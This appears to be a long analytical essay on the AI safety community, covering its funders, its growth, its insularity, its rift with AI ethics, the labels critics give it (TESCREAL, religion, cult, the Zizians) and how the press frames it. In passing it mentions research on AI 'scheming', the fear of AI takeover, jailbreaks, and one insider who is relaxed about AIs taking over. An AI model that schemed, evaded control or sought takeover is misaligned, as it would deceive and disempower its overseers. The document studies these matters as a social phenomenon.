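The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argued that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can print. The issue's critical stance doesn't make the study's description wrong. For years, safety researchers made a rather similar complaint that mainstream computer science had no room for their subject.

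### Money, training and places to meet

Federal agencies in the United States have little appetite for alignment research, so most safety organisations outside the companies depend on donors who fear the effects of advanced AI. The largest appears to be Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that it put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI" in roughly the two years from January 2024. The recipients included universities and individual researchers as well as nonprofits. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's criticism of the field is, if anything, more credible for having come at some risk to itself.)

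The community lost a funder in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund closed. By that September, the fund had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI. The community survived partly because it still had Open Philanthropy's support, but it became even more dependent on that one donor. A dominant donor can influence what people study without telling anyone what to conclude. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability "misguided". This research tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do, and Hendrycks attributed its popularity to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and of "associated grantmakers".

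The best-known training programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 the programme was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS and a similar course called ARENA get much of their money from the same small circle of donors. University groups reach people earlier, and many in the field credit these groups with steering their careers.

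A programme that turns away most applicants probably affects the field more through its choice of applicants than through its advertising. If mentors prefer applicants who already know the forums and share their assumptions, the field could grow very fast with little change in its members' views. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is tempting to choose acquaintances because strangers have to be vetted, while with an acquaintance "it's just so much easier".

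The community also meets in person. The nonprofit that runs LessWrong owns Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that hosts conferences, workshops and parties. Every December, rationalists in Berkeley and several other cities hold a Secular Solstice, an evening of songs and speeches about humanity's past and its uncertain future. Someone who attends with friends and colleagues has more to lose by leaving the community than someone who only reads its website.

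### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and staff working on policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

The author compiled lists of organisations, with help from an AI research tool, and used each organisation's website to estimate its staff numbers. Only ten of the 70 entries on the technical list date from before 2017. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 workers in one entry and 40 in the other. The policy list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for work on AI's present effects on society. An employee of another listed group, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 staff did relevant work.

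Other errors make the count too low, and they are probably larger. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety workers and OpenAI 15, which seems low for companies of their size. One academic commented that the list overlooked Chinese institutes, and that many people, particularly in universities, work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves in those terms. The figure of 1,100 is better understood as a count of people at known AI safety organisations than of everyone who does such work.

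Nearly a fifth of the growth came from three government bodies that didn't exist in 2022. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation account for about 135 of the workers listed. These jobs show that the subject has gained official standing. They don't show that 135 more people have joined the community Ahmed and colleagues describe, since governments usually open offices for reasons other than a forum persuading their staff.

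### Social life around the laboratories

The journalist Jasmine Sun attends parties and conferences in San Francisco's AI scene and interviews researchers at the leading companies off the record, for about an hour each. Sun asks them what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, and told Qureshi, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, in June 2026 that almost none had an answer, whatever their politics. Most people Sun knows in the industry expect AI to displace workers on a large scale within a few years.

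They keep building it anyway, for reasons that include optimism, a belief that nobody can stop the technology, and fear for their own futures. Many think that anyone who doesn't own shares in a frontier AI company will have no economic power later on. In the full interview, which 80,000 Hours published, Sun says this belief helps explain why so much talent flows to a few companies. The belief draws people in whether or not it is true, because if enough of a researcher's friends expect to need shares in an AI company, turning down a job at one starts to look reckless.

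Some influential people in this scene don't mind the thought of AIs taking over. One, worried that humans would stay in charge, asked Sun, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the companies. But it is a reason to distinguish the people around the laboratories from the AI safety community, which exists to prevent an AI takeover.

Sun also thinks that insularity makes people misjudge the public. Many researchers are excited about a future of endless leisure on a universal basic income, which Sun says is very unpopular with Americans, most of whom want to work. Sun's evidence is anecdotal, since nobody else can check the interviews and some were with friends. It is much more reliable on what people in these circles say to one another than on how many of them believe it.

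Some safety researchers have conflicts of interest because their friends, housemates or partners work at the companies they are supposed to scrutinise. The founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, came from those companies, and others came from funders and career organisations linked to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The people Transformer spoke to thought that their colleagues generally handled such conflicts in good faith. But an outsider can't easily confirm that, and has some reason to discount a reassuring test result when the testers socialise with the people whose models they test.

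### Publishing outside the journals

In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because a researcher who writes only for colleagues will hear from people who share the same assumptions and may have the same blind spots.

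Speed is a better reason for safety researchers to bypass conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that this is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in machine learning is also poor, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots. Machine learning researchers outside safety also often read important papers online long before the conference, but safety researchers are more unusual in sometimes not writing a paper at all. For researchers at companies, their employer is a further obstacle to publishing. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for anything unflattering before approving publication.

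Isolation has caused some visible problems. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the older field's literature and reinvent its methods. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to the studies of ape language that went wrong some 50 years ago. They warn that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect superintelligence soon may read too much into a model's behaviour. Several of those who wrote the paper worked at the UK AI Security Institute, one of the field's largest employers, so the paper is also evidence that the community can produce its own critics.

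The community usually replies that universities left it no choice, and there is a good deal of truth in this. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to meeting "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A researcher who couldn't find a willing supervisor or a competent reviewer in 2012 had little reason to wait for one. LessWrong's reputation then widened the gap with academia, as Krueger has argued, because academics who came across its more confident and poorly supported claims concluded that its users didn't know what they were talking about.

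The reply is a better explanation of why the community built its own institutions than of why researchers should stay in them now. Saphra says safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. By my count of the groups on the 2025 list, about a fifth of the technical workers belong to university teams, including ones at MIT, Stanford and Peking University. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely about safety in the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Plenty of safety research evidently goes through peer review, though not necessarily the research by the people who post on LessWrong.

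*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests a compromise that wouldn't depend on journals. Researchers would have to share the materials behind their results, document how they checked those results, and disclose how others had tried to disprove them. Outsiders could then test a claim without belonging to the network that produced it. This would help more with experiments than with arguments about what a superintelligence would want.

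### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers often work in the same departments as safety researchers and go to the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups write papers together. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers, using keyword lists and then a language model to remove false matches. They labelled a paper "mixed" if it matched keywords from both lists, and labelled authors according to their papers. They mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

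One co-authorship study reports that 83.1% of collaborations joined researchers from the same camp, either AI safety or AI ethics. If co-authors had paired up without regard to camp, the figure would have been about 50%. The camps are also less connected through chains of co-authors than chance would predict. Within five steps, 16.9% of possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the camp labels were random.

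However, the paper goes too far in describing the field as "deeply insular". Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had published on both subjects. The reported percentages for safety researchers (73.5%), ethics researchers (68.2%) and everyone (83.1%) are exactly consistent only if the calculation used two groups, with no mixed group. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each to one of the two groups. Either way, it is wrong to say that over four-fifths of collaborations were between people who work exclusively on one subject.

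The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps. This makes the links look fragile, but most of the concentration would appear between any two groups drawn from the same network, because a few people in machine learning write papers with a great many others. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%.

The study also doesn't compare this gap with gaps between other specialisms. Researchers in computer vision and speech recognition may not write together much either, and that isn't considered a schism. This gap is different because the two groups often disagree about which harms deserve money and attention. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field tends to describe itself in terms of catastrophic risks, which excludes work such as a study of racial bias in hiring software. That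 study would count under the simpler view, which the paper also considers, that AI safety is any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

One attempt to bring the AI safety and AI ethics communities together is a conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was founded in 2024. Roytburg and Miller welcome the conference but note that its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

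### How united the community is

AI safety clearly has an epistemic culture. Its members treat forecasts, thought experiments and tests of today's models as evidence about machines that don't exist yet, and they judge one another partly by forum posts and forecasting records. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* traces this culture to cybernetics and transhumanism. AI safety may also be an epistemic community in Haas's sense, depending on how much agreement the term requires.

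People who work on AI safety only partly agree about how AI might go wrong. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 specialists about this and about what the field should do. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean met more opposition to such views than expected and found the field more divided than outsiders might think. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is, but they do show that people can hold respected positions in the field without accepting its best-known argument.

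Members disagree even more about policy. MIRI wants governments to ban superintelligence, while Anthropic is trying to build very powerful AI before less careful companies do. Both say they want to prevent a catastrophe, but almost everyone wants that, and a common policy enterprise ought to involve some agreement about what to do now.

Haas's idea allows for some conflict. Adler (1992) studied the American experts whose ideas about nuclear arms control became the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union. They were several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. AI safety may have similar common ground in testing models for dangerous abilities, which people can support whether they want to ban the technology or build it.

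The requirement of recognised expertise is easier to meet than it was a few years ago. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of the community's political relevance in a US Senate plan for AI that included a section on safeguarding against AI's risks. Haas's test of behaviour is harder to apply, because no experiment has yet settled whether advanced AI would escape human control. If one did, the community's organisations would probably not all respond in the same way. A nonprofit that measures what models can do resembles the whale biologists and could change its advice if its results changed. Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt, is closer to the environmentalists. According to the 2025 list, MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy in 2024. The AI safety community seems to contain one or more epistemic communities rather than being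 one itself.

The community is also becoming a smaller part of the research that is called AI safety. Roytburg and Miller's data include 9,634 authors who published only on safety, many times the roughly 600 technical workers on the 2025 list. Most had a single paper in the data, and many were presumably ordinary machine learning researchers who had worked on problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics in natural language processing were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." None of those reasons requires a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Someone working on AI safety today may have just needed a thesis topic, whereas a decade ago they would very likely have read Yudkowsky or Bostrom and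 feared extinction.

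## Names that scholars and critics give these communities

Critics are more likely to call these groups "TESCREAL", a "religion" or a "cult" than an "epistemic community", a term few of them use. Sociologists use a blander term, "social movement". Each name implies checkable claims about what members believe or how they treat one another. A name may suit one group but not related groups, and much of the disagreement over names comes from applying one name to all of them.

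### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined this acronym in 2023. Torres was curating a series on eugenics at the time, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion between the two. The letters cover seven movements or beliefs, which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines roughly as follows:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to live far longer and gain new abilities.
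- **Extropianism:** people should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- **Singularitarianism:** people will build a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- **Cosmism:** nearly the same thing as extropianism.
- **Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism:** the two communities and the moral view that this history has already met.

Gebru and Torres asked why AGI had become such a dominant goal in AI. They argue that the values behind the goal go back to Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded.

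In their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres infer that these communities share a project from the people and ideas they have in common. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did much to start longtermism and rationalism, came out of the later transhumanist scene, and people from the same circles helped to fund or inspire DeepMind and OpenAI. In Gebru and Torres's view, the ideas passed on include ranking minds by intelligence and hoping to replace today's humans with something better. They conclude that the old eugenicists' prejudices survive among the people racing to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps those people escape accountability. They would rather engineers built systems for defined tasks, which can be tested.

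The personal links are real, and there is also some evidence of inherited attitudes. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among the ways humanity could lose its potential. He thought rising IQ scores and genetic engineering made this unlikely. In January 2023 he apologised for an email he sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, which used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The paper and the email are much weaker evidence of what everyone else under the label thinks. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists too, but we can infer little from that about what statisticians think today.

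The label also groups people who want to stop AI development with people who want to speed it up. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay will be responsible for the deaths of people AI could have saved. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on the main practical question than Andreessen is.

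Gebru and Torres can reply that both camps expect a well-made superintelligence to bring utopia and disagree mainly about the odds. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, partly agrees. Brennan says Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider to Silicon Valley may need a word for these shared premises, which insiders no longer notice, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as though they accepted all of them, when an effective altruist can easily worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

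Globaia, which published a digest of the paper's definitions, similarly cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection. TESCREAL is therefore mostly a theory of where the goal of AGI came from. There are simpler theories, chiefly that a machine able to do most jobs would make its owners very rich. TESCREAL has little bearing on Hinton and Bengio, who came to fear extinction without adopting any of the seven ideologies.

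Torres's deeper worry is about what people might do for the sake of a perfect future. If preventing extinction protects trillions of future lives, almost any harm to people alive now could seem worthwhile. Brennan replies that people who fear AI generally expect it well before 2100, so they don't need to count trillions of future lives to justify their concern. Brennan also says that longtermist philosophers treat arguments that tiny probabilities could justify mass killing as paradoxes to be solved. This second reply is less reassuring because, as Brennan admits, these movements have no agreed rule for when to stop following an argument. Members call stopping "getting off the crazy train", and everyone gets uncomfortable when asked how they chose where to stop.

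Outsiders still have no agreed name for these communities. When fear of extinction became front-page news in September 2026, Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, proposed "ERL" (effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism) in the site's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He had previously been only loosely aware of these movements. He called the popular versions of ERL absurd but warned readers not to conclude that AI was therefore fine. ERL leaves out the futurist ideologies included in TESCREAL, so it fits the AI safety community's institutions better.

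### Religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he argued that these books retell the ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In their version, the present world is flawed and human bodies are weak, but a break in history is coming, after which people's minds will live on in perfected machine bodies. Geraci also thought these promises helped the field win prestige and money.

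The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists and groups that discuss superintelligence, and found despair as well as hope. In a 2018 article she examined Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post. Singler treated the idea as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in apparently secular life, and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the stakes are infinite.

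Popular critics tend to use the comparison to religion as a reproach. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, calls Yudkowsky a prophet and says he has apostles. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, describes "an eschatological movement", meaning one concerned with the end of the world, that awaits a "Machine God". Johnson has a point that rationalists who want to speed up AI and rationalists who dread it expect the same thing to arrive. He is less reliable when he writes that effective altruism puts threats to the whole species ahead of saving poor people's lives, since its donors have bought malaria nets on a very large scale.

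A set of beliefs can resemble a religion in its story, in what it does for believers, or in the evidence behind it. The optimists Geraci studied tell a story that closely resembles a religious one, while the story told by people who fear extinction resembles one less. In a biblical apocalypse, God is certain to win and the faithful are saved, whereas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, those who believed the warning die with everyone else. Nuclear strategists also tell stories about the end of the world, so telling one isn't a very good test of whether a belief is religious.

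These communities somewhat resemble religions in their social function. Rationalists hold a Secular Solstice, and many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income to charity, much like a tithe. Torres calls TESCREALism a secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the meaning and hope that religion provides. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if working together for a better world counts as a religion, "I'm all for religion". Brennan more or less accepts the description but denies that it is a criticism. The description fits the close-knit parts of the community, though, and may not fit a doctoral student who writes one paper on jailbreaks.

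The comparison with religion is weakest on evidence. Religions usually rest their central claims on revelation or tradition, while the case for AI risk rests on arguments that anyone can dispute and, increasingly, on experiments. Hinton and some of the worried forecasters changed their estimates in response to events, and people don't normally revise scripture this way. Still, nobody can yet test what a superintelligence would want, and some newcomers accept the answer because people they admire accept it, which is common in both religion and physics.

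### Cult

Sociologists have often used "cult" for any small new religion, but many now avoid the word because in everyday speech it implies control and abuse. Nonreligious groups can also control their members. The sociologist Janja Lalich compared the Heaven's Gate group with a Marxist party she once belonged to and found similar methods in both. Three signs are relatively easy to check: whether membership is closed, whether a leader controls members' lives, and whether members lose a great deal by leaving.

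Most rationalist and effective altruist groups don't look like cults by these standards. Anyone can read LessWrong or go to a local meetup, and a student can leave an effective altruist group by no longer turning up. Yudkowsky is very influential, but other people in AI safety publicly reject his near-certainty of doom and keep their standing. Leaving is harder in the close-knit circles of Berkeley, and people who attack the movement afterwards can suffer for it. Torres, a former longtermist, has received death threats and harassment. Brennan condemns these and argues that no thinker in the movements supports them. Brennan also argues that one hostile person in ten thousand is enough to produce them.

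Yudkowsky warned in a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", that groups drift toward becoming cults unless their members keep working against it. In "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", published in Asterisk magazine in 2025, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which ended up dealing with demons.

One of the groups is Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011 and which did its own psychology research. In his newsletter The Ruffian, Ian Leslie relays Brennan's account that employees went through intense "debugging" of their minds and that the group literally aimed to take over the world. In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long account of secrecy, psychological harm and fear of the consequences of leaving. Anders replied in a public letter, expressing sympathy for people who had had bad experiences.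 If Curzi's account is accurate, Leverage showed all three signs to some degree in those years, but her account is one person's testimony.

Curzi's post prompted Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, to write one about the circles around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. She wrote that she had a psychotic episode in 2017, and described secrecy at work and frightening talk of catastrophe. Scott Alexander replied that one circle of acquaintances deserved more of the blame than either organisation, but others disputed this. Taylor's complaint is serious, but it describes a stressful workplace and social scene more than a group under one person's control.

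Brennan attributes the pattern partly to ideas and partly to how groups spend their time. Rationalists learn to take ideas seriously and to believe that they personally can do something about large problems, so they are more willing than most people to act on strange conclusions. This seems to go wrong mainly in groups that hold very long conversations about psychology and relationships within the group. Groups did better when they were learning to program, writing papers for outsiders or building a giant dome at a desert festival. This is probably because programmers can see when their code doesn't run, but a theory about a housemate's subconscious is hard to disprove. Brennan's remedies include checking ideas against reality and keeping ties outside the group.

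Brennan has also applied the idea of a "cultic milieu" to rationalists. The sociologist Colin Campbell introduced the term in 1972 to describe a loose scene of people drawn to knowledge that mainstream institutions reject, from which small cults keep forming. On this view, people become rationalists because they distrust authority and like to work things out for themselves, not because they are unusually good at thinking. That would explain how an open community could produce closed groups. But it is hard to tell whether half a dozen such groups is unusually many, because nobody seems to have counted how many group houses and small projects the community has had, or how many closed groups a similar scene, such as yoga or startups, produces.

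### The Zizians

The word "cult" appears most often in coverage of the Zizians, a small group named after Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, calls them "a radical offshoot of the rationalists". The group had turned against the rationalist community well before the violence. In November 2019, police in California arrested LaSota and three others who were protesting at a local rationalist group's event.

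ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) links the group to six deaths in four incidents. The table lists the main charges and the last reported status of each case.

| Incident | Deaths | Main charges | State of the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind, California, November 2022 | One member of the group | Attempted murder, against Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao | Trial postponed, April 2025 |
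| Shooting in Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Rita and Richard Zajko | Murder, against their daughter Michelle Zajko | New charges in June 2026; Zajko denies involvement |
| Stabbing of Lind, January 2025 | Lind | Murder, against Maximilian Snyder | In custody in spring 2025; death penalty possible |
| Shootout in Vermont, January 2025 | The border agent David Maland and one member of the group | Murder of Maland, against Teresa Youngblut | Not guilty plea; before trial in September 2026; death penalty possible |

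All of these are accusations. Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, reports that Youngblut's lawyers dispute the police accounts of the shootout. In September, Keays attended the first hearing in the case in more than a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). The authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader, but the Maryland charges against her are for trespassing, guns and drugs, not killing. Her lawyers say that she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reports that in November she was preparing to represent herself on a federal gun charge.

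Some reports have been less careful. Courthouse News' *Judge continues trial of two radical ‘Zizian’ followers for attempted murder* (2025) and the newsletter Read Max both called the six deaths murders, although two of the dead were members of the group, one of whom died during an attack that members allegedly started. Courthouse News also called the Zizians an "anti-AI group". They apparently shared radical beliefs about AI, but also about veganism, animal rights and gender identity. The people they allegedly attacked were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent, so fear of AI doesn't obviously explain any of the killings.

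Even "cult" fits less well than the headlines suggest, because a violent group doesn't necessarily control its members. The Ruffian reports that Snyder had read LaSota's blog but never met her, which makes Snyder sound more like a radicalised reader than a follower under LaSota's control. Zajko's estrangement from her parents in the year before they died is more typical of a cult, although families also fall out for many other reasons.

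The Ruffian adds that the Zizians appall most rationalists. It would be unfair to describe the whole community by a group that picketed its events. But rationalists can't claim to have no connection to the Zizians, who came out of the same scene, and Brennan finds some of the same habits in groups that never hurt outsiders.

### Social movement

In 1992 the sociologist Mario Diani defined a social movement as, roughly, an informal network of people and organisations that share an identity and take part in a political or cultural conflict. The term is neutral, and it also explains some features of these communities that the hostile names make seem odd or sinister.

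Social movements often recruit through friends. Doug McAdam compared volunteers who went to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters with people who were accepted to the same project but stayed home. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went had more close ties to other volunteers. People who work on AI safety similarly credit personal contacts more than books for their careers, which can be explained without a theory of brainwashing. Movements also tend to split over tactics, as MIRI and Anthropic have, and large ones often have a violent or bizarre fringe that the rest disown.

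Brennan makes this argument against Torres, whose complaints include fundraising, working with governments and advising people on how to talk to journalists. "All social movements do these things", Brennan writes. That is true, but a movement with rich donors and friends inside the AI companies deserves more scrutiny than one without them. Brennan defends the movement in a similar way over Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, pointing out that every sufficiently large movement contains people who do evil things. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks effective altruism recommends fraud, but it doesn't do much to explain why the movement's leaders trusted him.

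The category best fits effective altruism and campaigns such as Pause AI. It fits salaried safety researchers less well because many of them have no shared identity beyond a job title.

### What members call themselves

The communities' own names also cause problems. In philosophy, "rationalist" refers to thinkers such as Descartes, who held that reason can yield knowledge without experience. A writer in Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, recalls being "intensely confused" on first hearing of modern rationalists, and points out that the word covers both a set of ideas and a particular community in the Bay Area. Marshall wondered how the community had come to claim the word as its own. Some members prefer "aspiring rationalist", which sounds less boastful.

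Effective altruists once jokingly called themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders", according to Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* (2022). In 2011, the founders of a new umbrella organisation in Oxford voted for a more formal name. The Daily Eudemon's *Rational Magic* describes disillusioned former rationalists who call themselves "postrationalists" or "this part of Twitter" (TPOT).

Many people reject all of these names, and hardly anyone calls themselves a TESCREAList except as a joke. Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, argued in 2014 that effective altruism is a question (how to do the most good) and not an ideology, so nobody has to accept a set of answers. Others accept some of a movement's beliefs but dislike the rest, or don't want strangers to judge them by the Zizians.

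Refusing these labels can look evasive, and sometimes it probably is. A person can take a movement's grants and live in its group houses for years, then tell a reporter that they don't identify with the term. But a machine learning professor who signs a letter about extinction and has never been to a meetup can reject the labels simply because they don't apply to them.

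## How the press portrays people who fear extinction from AI

Most people know LessWrong and AI safety researchers only from the news, where a journalist has a few hundred words to show what sort of person is talking. The angle a journalist takes is called a frame. The communication scholar Robert Entman described framing in 1993 as emphasizing some parts of an event in a way that suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it.

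The way a story is framed can mislead readers even when every fact in it is true. One reporter may write that a researcher gave up shares to resign, and another that the same researcher once took a scholarship from a donor with an agenda. Both may be right, but the first reporter's readers will trust the researcher much more than the second's.

Five frames recur in coverage of people who fear extinction from AI.

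| Frame | Whom readers think they are meeting | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eccentric prophet | A clever oddity with a strange following | The New York Times on the blog Slate Star Codex, February 2021 |
| Repentant expert | An inventor who regrets the invention | The New York Times on Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 |
| Hidden influence network | An agent of rich donors | Politico on policy staff in Washington, October 2023 |
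| Insider whistleblower | An employee exposing an employer | The New York Times on Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2024 |
| Political enemy | A danger to the country or to public order | Coverage of the attack on Sam Altman's home, April 2026 |

### Prophets and penitents

Scott Alexander wrote Slate Star Codex, one of the main rationalist blogs, without giving his surname. In June 2020 he took the blog down because Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, planned to publish his surname. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared in February 2021. He presented the blog as a way to understand how technology leaders think, and explained that many rationalists feared AI might destroy humanity and that some of the blog's admirers were building AI. He gave far more space to the offensive opinions tolerated on the blog than to the reasons for this fear.

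Alexander replied on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the article was hostile and misled by association. His best example was Metz's sentence saying that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" and then mentioning Murray's claims about race and IQ, when the post in question had agreed with Murray about poverty. The objection seems fair. But Metz was right about the readership, and it was newsworthy that people at the leading AI companies took the blog seriously.

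Some people make this portrayal easy. When Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early 2026, his resignation letter had four footnotes and ended with a poem. The letter warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, one of which was AI. PC Gamer mocked it at length and summed up part of his message as "all you need is love, man". The poem got much more attention than Sharma's last project at the company, on how AI assistants can distort people's humanity.

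Metz also wrote the best-known story about a repentant expert. On 1 May 2023 he reported that Hinton, the "Godfather of A.I.", had left Google to warn of the dangers of AI and that part of him regretted his life's work. The same day, Hinton publicly corrected the implication that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted responsibly.

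The 2021 and 2023 articles described much the same fear, but the first presented it as a curious belief of bloggers and the second as the considered judgement of a great scientist. Some of that difference is reasonable, because Hinton's expertise is relevant and ChatGPT had appeared in between. But a reader of either article would have learned more about who held the belief than about whether it was well founded.

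### Money and influence

Effective altruism received favorable press in the summer of 2022. Time put William MacAskill on its cover in August, and many profiles treated the movement's donors as earnest and a little odd. But in October, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) criticized the flow of money to "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction", and reported old accusations that the movement engaged in white saviorism and preferred abstract mathematics to structural problems.

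FTX collapsed a few weeks later, and suspicion became the normal tone of press coverage. That November, The New York Times ran the headline "FTX's Collapse Casts a Pall on a Philanthropy Movement". Time reported in March 2023 that people had warned the movement's leaders about Sam Bankman-Fried years before. This was useful evidence about the leaders' judgement of people and money, but not about whether AI is dangerous.

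The association has lasted. Four years on, the socialist magazine Jacobin ran *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) under a photograph of Caroline Ellison, convicted for her part in the fraud, whom the EA fundraising body Manifund had recently hired. Jacobin complained that money meant for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

Politico covered the fear of extinction from AI as a story about political influence. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. He described a "sprawling network" pushing policymakers to put the AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda. That December, his *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (2023) covered the wider movement and its billionaires'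 money in Washington.

The payments were real, and the public had good reason to know about them. The word "network" also suggests that the fellows shared a purpose, which is harder to establish than who paid them. In another article that December, Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of fellows who worked on AI in Congress. Outside money for congressional staff is evidently common, and it raises the same doubts whoever provides it.

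Later stories of this kind made claims that went further beyond the evidence of the payments. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner investigated a media fellowship paid for by technology donors. By May 2026 the New York Post was claiming, in *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026), that the effective altruism movement had placed more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms to spread its philosophy. The Post counted the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein's appeals for charitable donations as part of the same story.

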